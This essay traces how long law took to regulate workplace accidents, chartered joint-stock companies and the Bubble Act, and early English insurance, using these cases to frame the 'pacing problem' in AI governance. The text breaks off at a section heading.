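# How Long Law Took to Absorb New Forms of Organization, and What That Implies for Governing AI

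## What a legal lag is and how to measure one

A legal lag is the time between the arrival of a new practice and the arrival of law made to fit it. People usually discuss legal lags in connection with machines, such as the car or the drone, but new ways of organizing business also produce them. Examples include insurance, the stock exchange and the joint-stock company, whose capital many investors hold in shares that they can sell. The railways also changed how companies were run. All of these spread for years, some for centuries, before settled rules governed them.

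Artificial intelligence has revived interest in these old delays. AI systems gain new abilities within months, while a statute can take years. Writers on technology law call this mismatch the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up. Whether history is any guide depends first on how long the old lags were, and their length changes a great deal with the dates one picks for their start and end.

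### New arrangements and old law

An organizational technology is a new way of arranging people, money or risk, as distinct from a new machine. Suppose twenty neighbors each put five dollars a month into a jar, and anyone whose bicycle is stolen can take out enough to replace it. This arrangement turns a rare, painful loss for one household into a small regular cost for twenty, and it can spread from street to street as a gadget would. It also creates problems the neighbors didn't have before. The treasurer might steal the money, members might fake thefts, and a month with many thefts might empty the jar.

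Four legal terms recur in the history of such arrangements. A charter is a document by which a ruler or legislature grants rights to a named body, often including the right to exist as a company. A statute is a written law passed by a legislature. The common law is the body of rules that judges in England, and in countries that adopted its system, have built up by deciding cases and following earlier decisions. A regulator is a public body that a statute empowers to write detailed rules for an activity, inspect those who carry it out and punish breaches.

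Existing law applies to the neighbors' jar from the first day, even though none of it was written for such jars. If the treasurer runs off with the money, that is theft. If the others refuse a member's honest claim, a court may well treat their understanding as a contract. But the neighbors have no rule about how much money the jar must hold or who is fit to look after it. A legal lag is therefore a delay in fitting rules to a practice, during which older rules still determine who bears the losses.

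### Where the clock starts and stops

There are three reasonable points from which to measure a legal lag. The first is first use, when somebody first tried the arrangement. Where records survive, this date is a matter of fact, but starting there makes the law look slow for ignoring something that hardly anyone did. The second is wide use, when enough people depend on the arrangement for its failures to matter to outsiders. This is the fairest start for most purposes, but the hardest to date, because somebody has to judge how many people are enough. The third is the first visible disaster, meaning the first failure large enough for the public and lawmakers to blame on the arrangement itself. Newspapers give the exact day of a disaster, but a historian who knows which statute came later will be tempted to pick the disaster just before it and so underestimate the lag.

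A legal lag can be measured to any of four endpoints. The first response is the first court ruling or statute aimed at the new thing, including a ban. A general statute covers the whole activity, or creates something that anyone may use, where earlier law dealt with one firm at a time. Working enforcement exists once a court procedure or public body has the powers and staff to apply the rule, and there is evidence that it does. Many statutes fall short of this. Massachusetts authorized private plans for compensating injured workers in 1908, but the law was a dead letter from the start, according to the National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws' *Historical Development of Workmen's Compensation* (1973). A settled rule is one that became the ordinary default and stayed so for a generation, so it can be identified only after that generation has passed.

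If a legislature bans bicycle jars in their first year, licenses them all in the twentieth and hires its first inspector in the fortieth, the lag is one, twenty or forty years, depending on which step counts as the law's response.

Dividing a lag into stages also helps show what would shorten it. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes the economist Milton Friedman's list of the stages of delay in economic policy, which begins with the gap between the need for action and the recognition of that need. Legal lags have similar stages: the time to notice a problem, the time to decide what to do and the time to put the decision into effect. Better statistics would help a country that takes fifty years to notice a problem, but not one that notices in two years and then argues for fifty. Not all of this time is wasted, since regulators often wait on purpose until a technology has matured enough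 for them to understand it, as Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*.

### Ogburn's test: accidents at work

William Ogburn, an American sociologist, made the best-known attempt to measure a lag in years. His book *Social Change* (1922) introduced the phrase "cultural lag", according to *Sociology and Scientism*. Ogburn argued that the parts of a society change at different speeds. Machines, buildings and goods, which he called material culture, tend to change first. The customs, institutions and laws by which people adjust to them, which he called adaptive culture, follow, sometimes decades later, and the two fit badly until then. In this scheme organization changes late, along with law. In the history of companies and insurance pools, organization changes first, but the same method of measurement works.

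Ogburn tested the idea on American workers hurt in industry. Under the common law of negligence, an injured person could recover damages only from someone who was at fault. Ogburn thought this suited a world of farms and hand tools, where accidents were few and master and servant knew each other. Then cases involving larger employers reached the courts. In *Priestley v. Fowler* (1837), an English court rejected the claim of a butcher's boy hurt when an overloaded cart gave way. A South Carolina court rejected a railroad fireman's claim in *Murray v. South Carolina Railroad* (1841). American judges went on to follow the Massachusetts decision in *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Rail Road* (1842).

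Farwell was an engineer whose train derailed because a switchman had carelessly left a switch across the track. According to Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, the court reasoned that by taking the job and its wage, Farwell had accepted its ordinary risks, including the carelessness of other employees. This is called the fellow-servant rule. Employers could also defeat a claim by showing that the worker knew of the danger and took the job anyway (assumption of risk), or that the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident (contributory negligence), even if the worker was only one percent to blame.

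Workers' compensation laws removed the need to prove fault. The employer pays for medical treatment and up to roughly two-thirds of lost wages, whoever caused the accident.

Ogburn found the end of the lag fairly easy to date. Before 1910 no state had such a law in force. Five did at the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920, and by January 1922 all but six of the 48 states had one. Ogburn chose 1915 as the point of change, give or take two or three years, because by the end of that year every highly industrialized state except Pennsylvania and Delaware had one in force.

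The start of the lag was harder to date, because nobody had counted industrial accidents in the early years and Ogburn had to estimate them. The census of 1870, the earliest with comparable figures, showed 3.5 million men in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. Data for 1913 implied about one death a year for every thousand such workers. If the same rate held in 1870, about 3,500 men died at work that year. Figures for 1917 showed about thirty injuries lasting four weeks or more, and a hundred shorter ones, for each death. At those ratios, 1870 had roughly 100,000 long disabilities and 350,000 short ones. Ogburn argued that even at half those rates, 1870 was hardly too soon for compensation laws. But 1840 did look too soon, because the country then had fewer than 3,000 miles of railroad and mined less than two million tons of coal, and American courts had not yet heard a case on the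 fellow-servant defense. Ogburn therefore put the need for new law somewhere between 1850 and 1870 and the lag at "about a half-century", though the dates give a range of 45 to 65 years.

Ogburn's hypothesis also required that the old law had worked badly in the interval, and the evidence for this is better. In a New York study of 902 accidents, 44 percent of the victims received nothing, not even medical expenses. An Illinois commission found that only 53 percent of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years. But the economic historian Price Fishback reports that about half the families in samples of fatal accidents received some payment, typically around a year's income, because most cases were settled without a trial. The old system still served families poorly when they lost a breadwinner.

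The weak point is the start date. Ogburn admitted that nobody knew the accident rate of 1870, and his estimate shows only that there were many accidents by then. Treating 1870 as the year when a legislature should have passed a compensation law is a judgment, and no country had a modern law of that kind until Germany passed one in 1884. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* notes that later critics attacked the whole concept of lag as subjective.

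### Moving the clock

The length of a legal lag depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. Here are the American lags, in years, for each choice.

| Start | First response: *Murray*, 1841 | General statute: Wisconsin, 1911 | Working enforcement: most industrial states, 1915 | Settled rule: forty states, 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use: steam railroads, about 1830 | 11 | 81 | 85 | 90 |
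| Wide use: Ogburn's 1850 to 1870 | response came first | 41 to 61 | 45 to 65 | 50 to 70 |
| Visible disaster: Cherry Mine fire, 1909 | response came first | 2 | 6 | 11 |

The lag is therefore two years or ninety, depending on how it is measured, and several of the end dates are also open to argument. Ogburn named an Alabama act of 1885 as the first statute to soften the common law, but the National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws found a Georgia act of 1855 that abolished the fellow-servant rule for railroads. Wisconsin's 1911 law is credited as the first general statute because it was the first to take effect and survive, though New York had passed one in 1910 that the courts struck down. A strict reader could date the settled rule to 1948, when Mississippi became the last state to legislate.

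The disaster row deserves the least trust. Horwitz Law's *105 Years of Workers' Compensation in Illinois*, a law firm's short history, traces the Illinois act of 1911 to the fire at Cherry, which killed 259 men and boys in a one-mine town. That may be right for Illinois. But the same history says that the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of March 25, 1911, which killed 146 people, prompted the New York law. New York's legislature had already passed its first compensation act the year before, and the state's highest court struck it down the day before the fire. If Ogburn's estimate is roughly right, thousands of Americans had also been dying at work every year since 1870, so only someone who already knew that a law followed would choose Cherry as the starting point.

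Witt's account gives another reason to question wide use as the starting point. He argues that the old rules made some sense while skilled workers still controlled much of how they did their jobs, and that compensation laws responded to the spread of "scientific management" in the first decade of the twentieth century, when managers took over the details of the work. On that view, the change that called for new law was organizational and came around 1900, which shortens the lag to ten or fifteen years. Witt does not deny that the old rules spared industry much of the cost of its accidents, so Ogburn's earlier date may still be reasonable from the standpoint of workers injured before 1900.

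The *Farwell* rule of 1842 became the default in American courts almost at once and stayed so for two generations, so it meets the ordinary definition of a settled rule. Measured to that date, the law of railroad accidents settled, in the employers' favor, about twelve years after the first railroads opened. Ogburn's half-century is the delay before a better rule replaced *Farwell*, so a lag to a settled rule means little unless one says which rule.

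The timing of legal change also varied between countries, so the machines did not determine it. Prussia made its railroads liable for injuries to employees as early as 1838, when English and American judges were limiting employers' liability. Germany had a national compensation system in 1884, and Britain had a more limited one in 1897. Ogburn pointed out that the German example had been available for Americans to copy for a quarter of a century.

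New York's records show the stages of its lag. If the need existed by 1870, the first draft did not appear until 1898, when a reform club proposed automatic compensation for some accidents. Labor organizations opposed it because they feared that state benefits would weaken workers' loyalty to the unions, and because they expected larger awards from the courts once the employers' defenses were gone. *The Rise and Fall of Workers' Compensation in New York* recounts that the legislature did not order an official inquiry until May 27, 1909, when it set up the Wainwright Commission. After the defeat in court, the state amended its constitution and passed a second act, which the governor signed on December 16, 1913. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *The Workmen's Compensation Law of New York State* (1913), the administrative provisions were scheduled to start on January 1,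 1914, and payments on July 1.

Counting from 1870, New York took 28 years to notice the problem, 15 to decide what to do and about six months to put the decision into effect. If the state noticed only when it ordered the inquiry, the first stage took 39 years and the second four and a half, but the total is still 44.

A change in who stood to gain shortened the second stage, there and elsewhere. By 1910 the unions had given up on the liability statutes, and the National Association of Manufacturers had endorsed compensation. *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* attributes the laws' rapid spread to employers, workers and insurers all expecting to benefit, because rising accident risk, new liability statutes and less friendly courts had made the old system unpredictable for everyone. Nine states passed lasting laws in 1911 alone. But the US Supreme Court did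 not confirm that a state could make compensation compulsory until March 6, 1917, in *New York Central Railroad v. White*, and by then many legislatures had avoided the legal risk by letting employers opt out.

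## Chartered trading companies and the Bubble Act, 1600 to 1825

England took about two and a half centuries to pass a general joint-stock company law that anyone could use. By the longest measure, American law took ninety years to deal with injured workers. For most of those two and a half centuries, a company could get full legal standing only through an individual grant, and the only general statute on the subject was a ban.

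### What the East India companies put together

The chartered joint-stock company combined two older forms. Medieval towns, colleges, guilds and monasteries used the corporation, which the law treated as a person separate from its members. A corporation could own property, go to court and outlive everyone in it, but it had no investors. Merchants used the joint stock, in which partners paid into a common fund, traded with it and divided what was left when the venture ended.

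Queen Elizabeth chartered the English East India Company in 1600, and the States-General, the federal assembly of the Dutch Republic, chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Both traded with Asia around the Cape of Good Hope. The Russia Company had already traded with pooled capital after 1553, but the legal historian Harris (2020), in *A new understanding of the history of limited liability*, counts the two East India companies as the first large and long-lasting corporations to do so.

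Asian trade tied up money for years, and the corporation helped keep it invested. If investors own a fund jointly, a bankrupt member's creditors may try to seize money from it, and any member who is short of money may ask for a share back. If a corporation owns the fund, the creditors can take the member's stake but not the fund's money. Zhang and Morley, in *The Modern State and the Rise of the Business Corporation*, call this protection entity shielding, and they call the rule that members cannot withdraw their money capital lock-in. Transferable shares made lock-in bearable, because an investor who wanted out could sell to someone else without taking money from the fund.

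From the start, the Dutch charter let any resident of the Netherlands subscribe, and it locked in for ten years the 6,424,588 guilders raised. That capital became permanent in 1612, according to *The Foundations of Shareholder Capitalism* (Watson, 2025), and Amsterdam had an active market in the shares. The English charter created "one body corporate and politic" but had no clause on joint stock. For decades the English company raised funds that it later paid out, and it sometimes made subscribers contribute more than they had promised. Its capital became permanent only in 1657, under a new charter from Oliver Cromwell, and the original investors could still leave at a valuation after seven years.

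### One charter at a time

Neither charter rested on a general company law. Each was in effect the whole law for one firm, and such charters usually included a monopoly over some trade. James I and Charles I sold so many monopolies that the grants began to conflict with one another. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament became the main source of incorporation and passed a separate act for each company. This process was expensive and gave a company's rivals a chance to block the act.

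The charters also had large gaps. Elizabeth's had no clause on whether shareholders must pay the company's debts. The Dutch charter excused directors from liability for unpaid salaries but had no rule for ordinary shareholders and none for insolvency. In 1622 the members of the Virginia Company, which James I had chartered to colonize the eastern coast of North America, debated at a meeting whether they were liable for its debts. One member had legal advice that only the corporation's goods were at risk, while another had advice that each member would have to pay out of his own estate.

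Watson argues that the courts consistently kept the corporation's debts apart from its members, who owed at most the unpaid part of their subscriptions. Harris thinks limited liability in its modern sense was not yet an issue, because these companies borrowed little at first. By 1685 the English company owed £783,890 against £1,703,422 of shareholders' capital, but it soon became a lender to the government and was perhaps too important to fail. Directors of the Dutch company's city chambers pledged their own persons and goods when they borrowed. The Dutch company became insolvent only in 1799, when the government revoked its charter and took over its assets and debts. Watson and Harris disagree less than they seem to, since judges did treat the corporation as a separate person, but nobody had yet had to work out what that meant for unpaid creditors in a liquidation.

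English bankruptcy law applied only to individuals, so creditors had no court procedure for closing a failed corporation, selling its property and sharing out the proceeds. If a corporation was dissolved, its land went back to the donor and its debts lapsed, as the lawyer Stewart Kyd explained in a 1793 treatise.

### The Bubble Act

Share ownership spread well beyond the great trading companies in the 1690s. Rossi's *Companies and Company Law in England, 16th to 19th Centuries* reports that by 1695 John Houghton's newspaper, which printed share prices, covered 137 joint-stock companies. Many soon disappeared. Some promoters never sought a charter, while others bought an old one and used it for a new business. For example, a company formed to make hollow sword blades became a bank after promoters bought its charter.

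The South Sea Company received its charter in 1711, along with a monopoly of the British slave trade to Spanish America, but its main business was government debt. Holders of £9 million of state debt exchanged it for shares in the company, and the Treasury paid the company 6 percent a year on that debt. In 1720 the company won the right to convert more than £30 million of further debt into shares, and agreed to pay the government up to £7.5 million in return.

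The profit depended on the share price. A creditor with a claim worth £1,000 would want ten shares at £100 each but only two at £500, which left more shares for the company to sell. The directors therefore needed the price to rise and had reason to resent anything else that attracted investors' money. Promoters launched several hundred companies in the first half of 1720, and only some had a real business in view. McColloch (2013), in *A Shackled Revolution?*, reports Harris's estimate that at the peak their nominal capital, the sums announced rather than the cash paid in, came to £224 million. Humphry Morice, Britain's highest-volume slave trader, tried to turn his private business into a joint-stock company that June, but the company never came into being. *‘Mr Morice is said to appear at the head’*, a conference paper on the episode, describes how he avoided the newspapers, spread word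 privately and heard from more than fifty would-be investors, including the future prime minister Robert Walpole.

The Bubble Act received royal assent on June 11, 1720. *The Bubble Act and the First Corporate Economy* (Pearson, 2023) notes that its opening article described failings in marine insurance and justified exclusive charters for two new London corporations. The clauses behind the act's nickname declared several practices "illegal and void". They prohibited acting as a corporate body, or raising and transferring shares in one, without the authority of a charter or an act of Parliament. They also prohibited using a charter to raise capital it was not meant to cover, and reviving an obsolete charter.

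South Sea shares peaked between late June and early August. On August 18, under pressure from the South Sea Company's directors, the authorities began proceedings under the Act against several smaller companies. Shares in those companies fell quickly. Many investors had bought with borrowed money, so losses in one stock forced them to sell others, and South Sea shares fell too. By September the South Sea Company's liabilities exceeded its assets by about £3 million.

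The Act came before both the peak and the collapse, so the long-held view that Parliament passed it in response to this crash is wrong. The economists Margaret Patterson and David Reiffen suggested in 1990 that Parliament wanted to sell more charters and so had to stop the trade in second-hand ones. McColloch objects that almost no prosecutions followed, and that Parliament already had a far better source of money in companies willing to take on its debt. The lack of prosecutions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a threat can bring in fees without being carried out, but the objection about money is hard to answer.

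The best-supported explanation for the Bubble Act is that the South Sea Company wanted it. Harris (1994), in *The Bubble Act*, found direct evidence of the company's involvement and classed the Act as special-interest legislation, and McColloch and Rossi agree. But Archibald Hutcheson, a member of Parliament on the committee that drafted the Act, was not serving the company. He had warned that its scheme would collapse, and he wanted a new public body to control share dealing but lacked the influence to get one.

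### A company without a charter

Crown and Parliament were reluctant to create business corporations after 1720, so lawyers built a substitute out of private law. They began with the partnership, which anyone could form without permission. Its default rules suited a pair of merchants far better than a large group of strangers, because any partner could commit the others to a deal, the death of one could dissolve the firm, and every partner was liable for all its debts. The lawyers used contracts to change as many of these rules as they could, and trusts to hold the firm's property.

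A trust divides ownership between a trustee, who legally owns the property, and beneficiaries, for whom the trustee must manage it. The Court of Chancery, a royal court that could grant remedies the common law courts lacked, had been enforcing trusts of family land since the 1390s. Rossi and Watson describe how promoters applied trusts to business, roughly as follows.

1. A few promoters signed a first agreement and invited other investors to join.
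2. The investors then entered into a longer contract, the deed of settlement. It fixed the capital, divided it into shares and laid down how a holder could transfer them.
3. The deed gave management to elected directors and took from ordinary shareholders the power to bind one another.
4. The deed also named trustees, placed the company's capital and assets in their hands and provided for replacing them.

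Entrepreneurs were using trusts to organize businesses before the Bubble Act. *The Common Law Corporation* (Morley 2016) reconstructs an early case from court reports. Around 1700 Thomas Houghton leased a water supply from the City of London and on the same day assigned the lease to four trustees, who were to divide the profits into 900 shares and sell them to the public at £10 each. Under trust law a bankrupt shareholder's creditors could take his shares but not the lease, which belonged to the trustees. The venture failed because the City's new pipe carried six tons of water an hour instead of nineteen, Houghton and the trustees refused to pay the rent, and the City sued. By then there were so many shareholders that the judges' reports describe bringing them all to court as "impracticable".

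Litigation remained a weakness of unincorporated companies. A corporation could sue in its own name, but the law treated an unincorporated company as a group of partners, who all had to join the action. A court confirmed in 1810 that trustees could avoid this by suing in their own names on promises made to them. Shareholders had more trouble suing the company itself, because Chancery usually required all the other shareholders to join, which made directors hard to hold to account.

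Members' liability for debts was a greater weakness. A clause in the deed limiting each member's losses bound the other members, but not a supplier who had never signed it. Insurance companies solved this by writing the limit into every policy, but that did not help a business with many small creditors, and no contract could limit what a company might owe to a stranger it had injured. In *Waugh v. Carver* (1793) the court held that people who agreed to share profits were partners, with a partner's liability, even if they had not meant to form a partnership. Less seriously, selling a share took more paperwork than in a corporation, and companies could struggle to find trustees, who were personally liable for the debts they contracted.

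Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Harris's chapter *Trusts, Partnerships, and the Unincorporated Company* (2000) argues that the form was not an adequate substitute for the corporation. Harris grants that it served charities and learned societies, but sees many obstacles for a profit-seeking business whose shareholders were strangers and kept changing. Morley argues that the trust came close to matching the corporation, and notes that when Parliament allowed incorporation by registration in 1844, only four of 882 existing unincorporated companies chose to incorporate.

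That is striking but not decisive, because those companies had already survived under their deeds, and registration meant hiring an auditor and disclosing their affairs. The 1844 Act also left shareholders liable for the company's debts, which was the worst defect of the old form. Rossi adds a better argument for Morley's side. Many firms that could have afforded a charter never bought one, perhaps because creditors of the time found it so hard to collect from shareholders. But nobody can count the businesses that never started.

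### Growth under the ban

Joint-stock companies spread despite the law. According to Harris's 2020 article, Britain had 24 of them in 1740, 61 in 1811 and 216 in 1834. Their total nominal capital was £20 million in 1760, £90 million in 1810 and £240 million in 1844. The last figure in each series dates from after the repeal, but capital more than quadrupled between 1760 and 1810, while the ban was in force. The £20 million of 1760 also shows how little of the £224 million announced in 1720 had been real.

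The unincorporated company accounts for only part of this growth. Morley cites the historians Mark Freeman, Robin Pearson and James Taylor, who surveyed 514 companies formed between 1720 and 1844. Of these, 224 were unincorporated, and nearly all of those used trustees. But only 17 of the 73 formed in the eighteenth century were unincorporated, so most of the early companies in the sample had obtained a grant.

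Canal companies were the largest group to do so. Bills for the Trent and Mersey Canal and the Staffordshire and Worcestershire Canal came before Parliament in 1766, and in the following decades it passed at least 122 acts incorporating canal companies. Together the companies raised more than £17 million before 1814. The Staffordshire and Worcestershire needed £100,000 and the Grand Junction, the biggest, £1.8 million. The acts made the companies legal persons but typically had no clause on shareholders' liability. Canal companies borrowed little and relied on calls, which are demands for the unpaid part of a share's price. A buyer might pay only 10 percent at first and the rest as the digging ran over budget.

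Manufacturers rarely obtained charters. The economic historians Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that the Bubble Act, together with a legal cap on interest rates, deprived private industry of capital. McColloch replies that early factories needed little fixed capital and could get short-term loans from local banks, and that manufacturers did not rush to incorporate after the Act's repeal. In the *Introduction* to a recent collection on the Act, Paul (2023) accepts that it had little effect on the English economy but leaves open what it did in Scotland and the empire. The evidence for England favors a small effect, though it comes from firms that managed to form.

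A system of individual grants worked tolerably well for starting companies but included almost no means of dealing with one that failed. The York Buildings Company held a 1690 charter to raise water from the Thames for London. In 1719 speculators bought the charter and used it to raise £1.2 million, and the company went into risky ventures that included lotteries. Its finances were shaky from 1720 onward. Creditors repeatedly went to court, and one group asked for an order forcing the company to call more money from its shareholders. In 1740 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Hardwicke, ruled that the court would not do this for a particular creditor except in "very extraordinary circumstances". No court could dissolve the company, and Parliament did so by a special act only in 1829, more than a century after the first signs of insolvency.

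### The repeal and the dates

The courts hardly used the Bubble Act for 88 years. Then in 1808 the Court of King's Bench threatened to hold a promoter liable under it, which exposed businesspeople who had grown used to ignoring the law. Some unincorporated companies sought private acts of Parliament for safety. A boom in new companies in the mid-1820s made the problem urgent, and Parliament repealed the Bubble Act on July 5, 1825.

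Harris (1997), in *Political economy, interest groups, legal institutions*, argues that neither a general shift in opinion toward free markets nor an appeal to the public benefit is enough to explain the repeal of the Bubble Act. He explains it by pressure from interest groups together with the habits and institutions of the judges. The judges also limited what repeal achieved. In the year of repeal, Lord Chancellor Eldon suggested that unincorporated companies might be illegal at common law whatever Parliament did with the Act, and courts went on treating their shareholders as partners. The repealing statute also let the Crown grant charters that left shareholders liable for some or all of the company's debts. The Attorney General, John Copley, expected this to make officials more willing to issue charters. The statute did not create a register, a regulator or a way to wind up a failed company.

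Here are the English lags, in years, on each clock.

| Start | First response: Bubble Act, June 1720 | General statute: registration, 1844 | Working enforcement: winding-up procedure, 1844 at the earliest | Settled rule: after 1844 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use: East India Company, 1600 | 120 | 244 | at least 244 | more than 244 |
| Wide use: 137 companies, 1695 | 25 | 149 | at least 149 | more than 149 |
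| Visible disaster: South Sea crash, autumn 1720 | response came first | 124 | at least 124 | more than 124 |

Several of the dates in the table are debatable. Counting from the Russia Company would add 47 years to the top row. An act of 1662 could count as the first response, though it covered only certain trading companies, whose shareholders it exempted from bankruptcy proceedings. The Bubble Act could count as a general statute because it covered every company without a grant, so 1720 would also be a defensible date in the second column. The table uses 1844 because that was when English law first offered incorporation to anyone who registered. The start of wide use is the least certain date, since many of the companies of 1695 soon vanished. Dating it from lasting growth might move it to the canal acts of the 1760s, which would cut the lag to a general statute to about eighty years.

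## Insurance, 1601 to 1945

The Bubble Act banned most companies that had no charter, but it also allowed the creation of two corporations to insure ships. By then, London merchants had been insuring one another for almost three centuries, mostly under rules they made themselves. Parliament first legislated on insurance in 1601, and until 1870 no British statute dealt with whether life insurers could pay their future claims. Merchants and judges did much of the governing in the meantime, so it is debatable whether the law was late.

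### How pooling works and where it fails

Suppose one ship in twenty sinks on a certain voyage. A merchant with £1,000 of goods in a single ship runs a 5 percent risk of losing everything. An underwriter, who signs at the foot of an insurance policy to accept part of any loss, can instead insure £10 of goods on each of a hundred ships. About five will sink, and almost always between one and nine, so charging a premium of 7 percent brings in £70 against average claims of £50. The preamble to the English act of 1601, *Commissions awarded to hear and determine Policies of Assurances made among Merchants*, describes the loss as falling "rather easily upon many than heavily upon few".

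Insurers can spread losses across many ships only if the ships are not all lost at once. In June 1693 a French fleet caught an Anglo-Dutch convoy of about 400 merchant ships off Portugal and took or destroyed at least 92 of them. Leonard (2014), in *Gresham and Defoe (underwriters)*, puts the loss at more than £1 million, much of it insured in London. At least nineteen underwriters could not pay all they owed, including Daniel Defoe, who later turned to writing. The House of Commons passed a bill to relieve them, but the House of Lords rejected it.

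Pooling also creates two problems that do not depend on bad luck. First, people can buy a policy on a ship in which they have no stake. Such a policy is a bet, and a bad one to allow because someone who stands to collect £2,000 on a £500 ship has a reason to want it to sink. Second, insurers collect premiums before they pay claims, so they may spend the money before claims come due. The gap is usually months for a sea voyage but can be forty years for a life policy.

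### Merchants' rules and merchants' courts

Italian merchants invented marine insurance around 1300. The earliest record of it in London that Leonard has found is of a dispute in 1426, when a Florentine merchant, Alexander Ferrantyn, took seventeen Italian insurers before the Lord Mayor for refusing to pay him £250. Spaniards had seized his ship and its cargo of Bordeaux wine, and he had bought both back through an agent. The court had no insurance law of its own to apply. Ferrantyn's policy referred to the customs of Florence, so each side promised to bring notarized testimony from there about what those customs were.

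Merchants could also change their rules quickly. *The Booke of Orders of Assurances* (Rossi, 2012) describes the case of William Algar, an English merchant in Calais who feared a French attack in 1558. Algar asked a stranger, John Johnson, to insure his goods in Flanders, and the policy covered them for Johnson or whoever else might own them. The French took the city and the goods, and the insurers refused to pay because London, following Italian practice, required a policy to name the true owner. Three merchants arbitrated the dispute and accepted the looser Dutch practice. Fifteen more signed the decision in approval. By 1580 nearly every known London policy had a clause covering unnamed owners.

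By 1574 several courts were competing for insurance cases, each with its own body of law, so it was unclear which rules applied. That December the Privy Council, the Queen's inner circle of ministers, ordered the Lord Mayor to have London's insurance customs written down, and it had to send several reminders. In January 1577 the city set up an Assurance Chamber of seven merchants, who sat twice a week and charged a penny for each pound in dispute. The merchants agreed on a code around 1582.

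According to Rossi, the Chamber's judges treated the code as evidence of custom and did not feel bound by it. The code required policies to be registered within four days of the first signature, and again if others signed later, but no known policy that took longer than four days to sign complied.

Some insurers refused to obey the Chamber's rulings and made claimants sue every underwriter separately in the royal courts. Parliament responded with an act in 1601 that replaced the Chamber with a court of fourteen commissioners: eight merchants, four lawyers, the Admiralty judge and the Recorder of London, the city's chief legal officer. The commissioners could jail anyone who defied a final decision, and a losing party had to pay or deposit the money before appealing to Chancery.

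Thomson (2017), in *John Vincent's Reading at Gray's Inn, 1668/9, on the Merchants' Assurances Act*, calls the Act the first English legislation on insurance and points out that it contained no rules about insurance itself. Lawyers still had to ask how merchants handled insurance in practice. At the lecture Thomson reconstructs, barristers argued about when insurers should pay for a ship that had sailed for India in 1665 and vanished. One proposed waiting seven years, by analogy with the bigamy statute's rule on missing spouses. The lecturer, John Vincent, preferred the merchants' custom, under which insurers paid after a year and a day without news and the owner gave security in case the ship turned up.

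The court did badly. It could not sit without five commissioners or punish witnesses who stayed away. An amending act of 1662 reduced the quorum to three and let a single commissioner take sailors' evidence before they went back to sea. But the common law judges had held in 1658 that a party who lost there could sue again in their own courts. The last trace of the court's activity dates from 1693. Goddard (2024), in a review of *Adrian B. Leonard. London Marine Insurance 1438–1824*, describes a market that went back to regulating itself by custom, with little state involvement.

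### Betting on other people's losses

Parliament next restricted who could sell marine insurance. In 1720 two corporations, the Royal Exchange Assurance and the London Assurance, became the only companies allowed to sell it, though individuals could still underwrite. Harris notes that even these corporations' shareholders did not have limited liability. Private underwriters had feared the monopoly would ruin them, but they gained from it because it kept other companies out until 1824. Many came to do business at Lloyd's, a coffee house popular with shipping men.

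The betting problem grew in the same years. Underwriters sold policies "interest or no interest", meaning that the buyer did not have to own any part of the ship or cargo, and the courts were willing to enforce them. Parliament made these policies void from August 1, 1746. In the act's preamble, printed in Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912), it blamed them for deliberate wrecks and for smuggling, since a smuggler could insure an illegal cargo without having to prove what it was. The act is known as the Marine Insurance Act 1745 because the parliamentary session had opened that year, so its title can mislead anyone measuring how long the law took to respond.

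This was the first English statute to require an insurable interest, meaning that the buyer must stand to lose something if the insured thing is lost. Someone with £1,000 of cargo and £1,000 of cover gains nothing if the cargo sinks. The act also banned reinsurance, by which one insurer pays another to take over a risk, unless the first insurer had died or become insolvent. Reinsurance allowed a different kind of bet, on changes in the premium. On Leonard's figures, the rate for the convoy of 1693 was 25 percent the day before the battle and 10 percent a few days after it, because the news had not reached London. An underwriter who had sold £1,000 of cover at the first rate and bought it back at the second would have cleared £150 without carrying any risk. But insurers also use reinsurance to shed risks too large for their own funds, and the ban lasted until 1864.

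The gamblers then turned to insuring lives and political events. In 1768 a London newspaper complained of policies at Lloyd's on the deaths and executions of named people, on war with France or Spain, and on the dissolution of Parliament. Some of the underwriters were so embarrassed that they left in 1769 and founded New Lloyd's, the direct ancestor of today's market. On March 4, 1774, they resolved against speculative insurance on lives, which they called "a Species of Slow Murder", and said they hoped other insurers would refuse it.

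Parliament legislated within months. Under the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, which is still in force, a policy on a life "or on any other event" is void if the buyer has no interest in that life or event. The policy must name the people who benefit, and they can recover no more than their interest is worth. Neither this act nor the earlier one defined an interest, so judges had to define it.

The most important of these judges was Lord Mansfield, Chief Justice of the King's Bench from 1756 to 1788. Earlier judges had tended to leave an insurance dispute to the jury, whose verdict did not establish a principle for the next case. Mansfield used special juries of London merchants, questioned them about their practice, and then stated a rule that later courts could follow. In *Carter v. Boehm* (1766), the governor of a British fort in Sumatra had insured it against capture by a European enemy, and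 the French took it. The underwriter complained that he had not been told how weak the fort was. Mansfield held that a buyer must disclose facts that only the buyer knows, but he found for the governor because an underwriter could be expected to find out or ask about the state of a fort in wartime. Londoners were also buying policies on whether the Chevalier d'Éon, a French diplomat, was a man or a woman, and in 1778 Mansfield's court held one void under the 1774 act.

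Mansfield also enforced the conditions that underwriters set on policyholders' conduct. In *De Hahn v. Hartley* (1786), a shipowner had promised that his ship would leave Liverpool with at least 50 hands. It left with 46 and picked up six more in Wales a few hours later, and an enemy captured it long afterwards. The insurers owed nothing, although the shortage had nothing to do with the loss. A shipowner who wanted cover therefore had to man and arm a ship as the underwriters required, well before any public inspector checked such things. Insurance can also make people careless, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers' demands outweigh that effect, with frontier AI as the test case.

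Insurers sometimes followed better rules than the courts set. In 1807 a court ruled that a coachmaker's firm could not collect on its policy on the life of William Pitt, the late prime minister, because Parliament had since paid his debts, including the one that gave the firm an insurable interest in his life. Life insurers mostly kept paying such claims anyway, because a reputation for refusing them was bad for business. The courts adopted the insurers' position in 1854.

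### Was this a lag?

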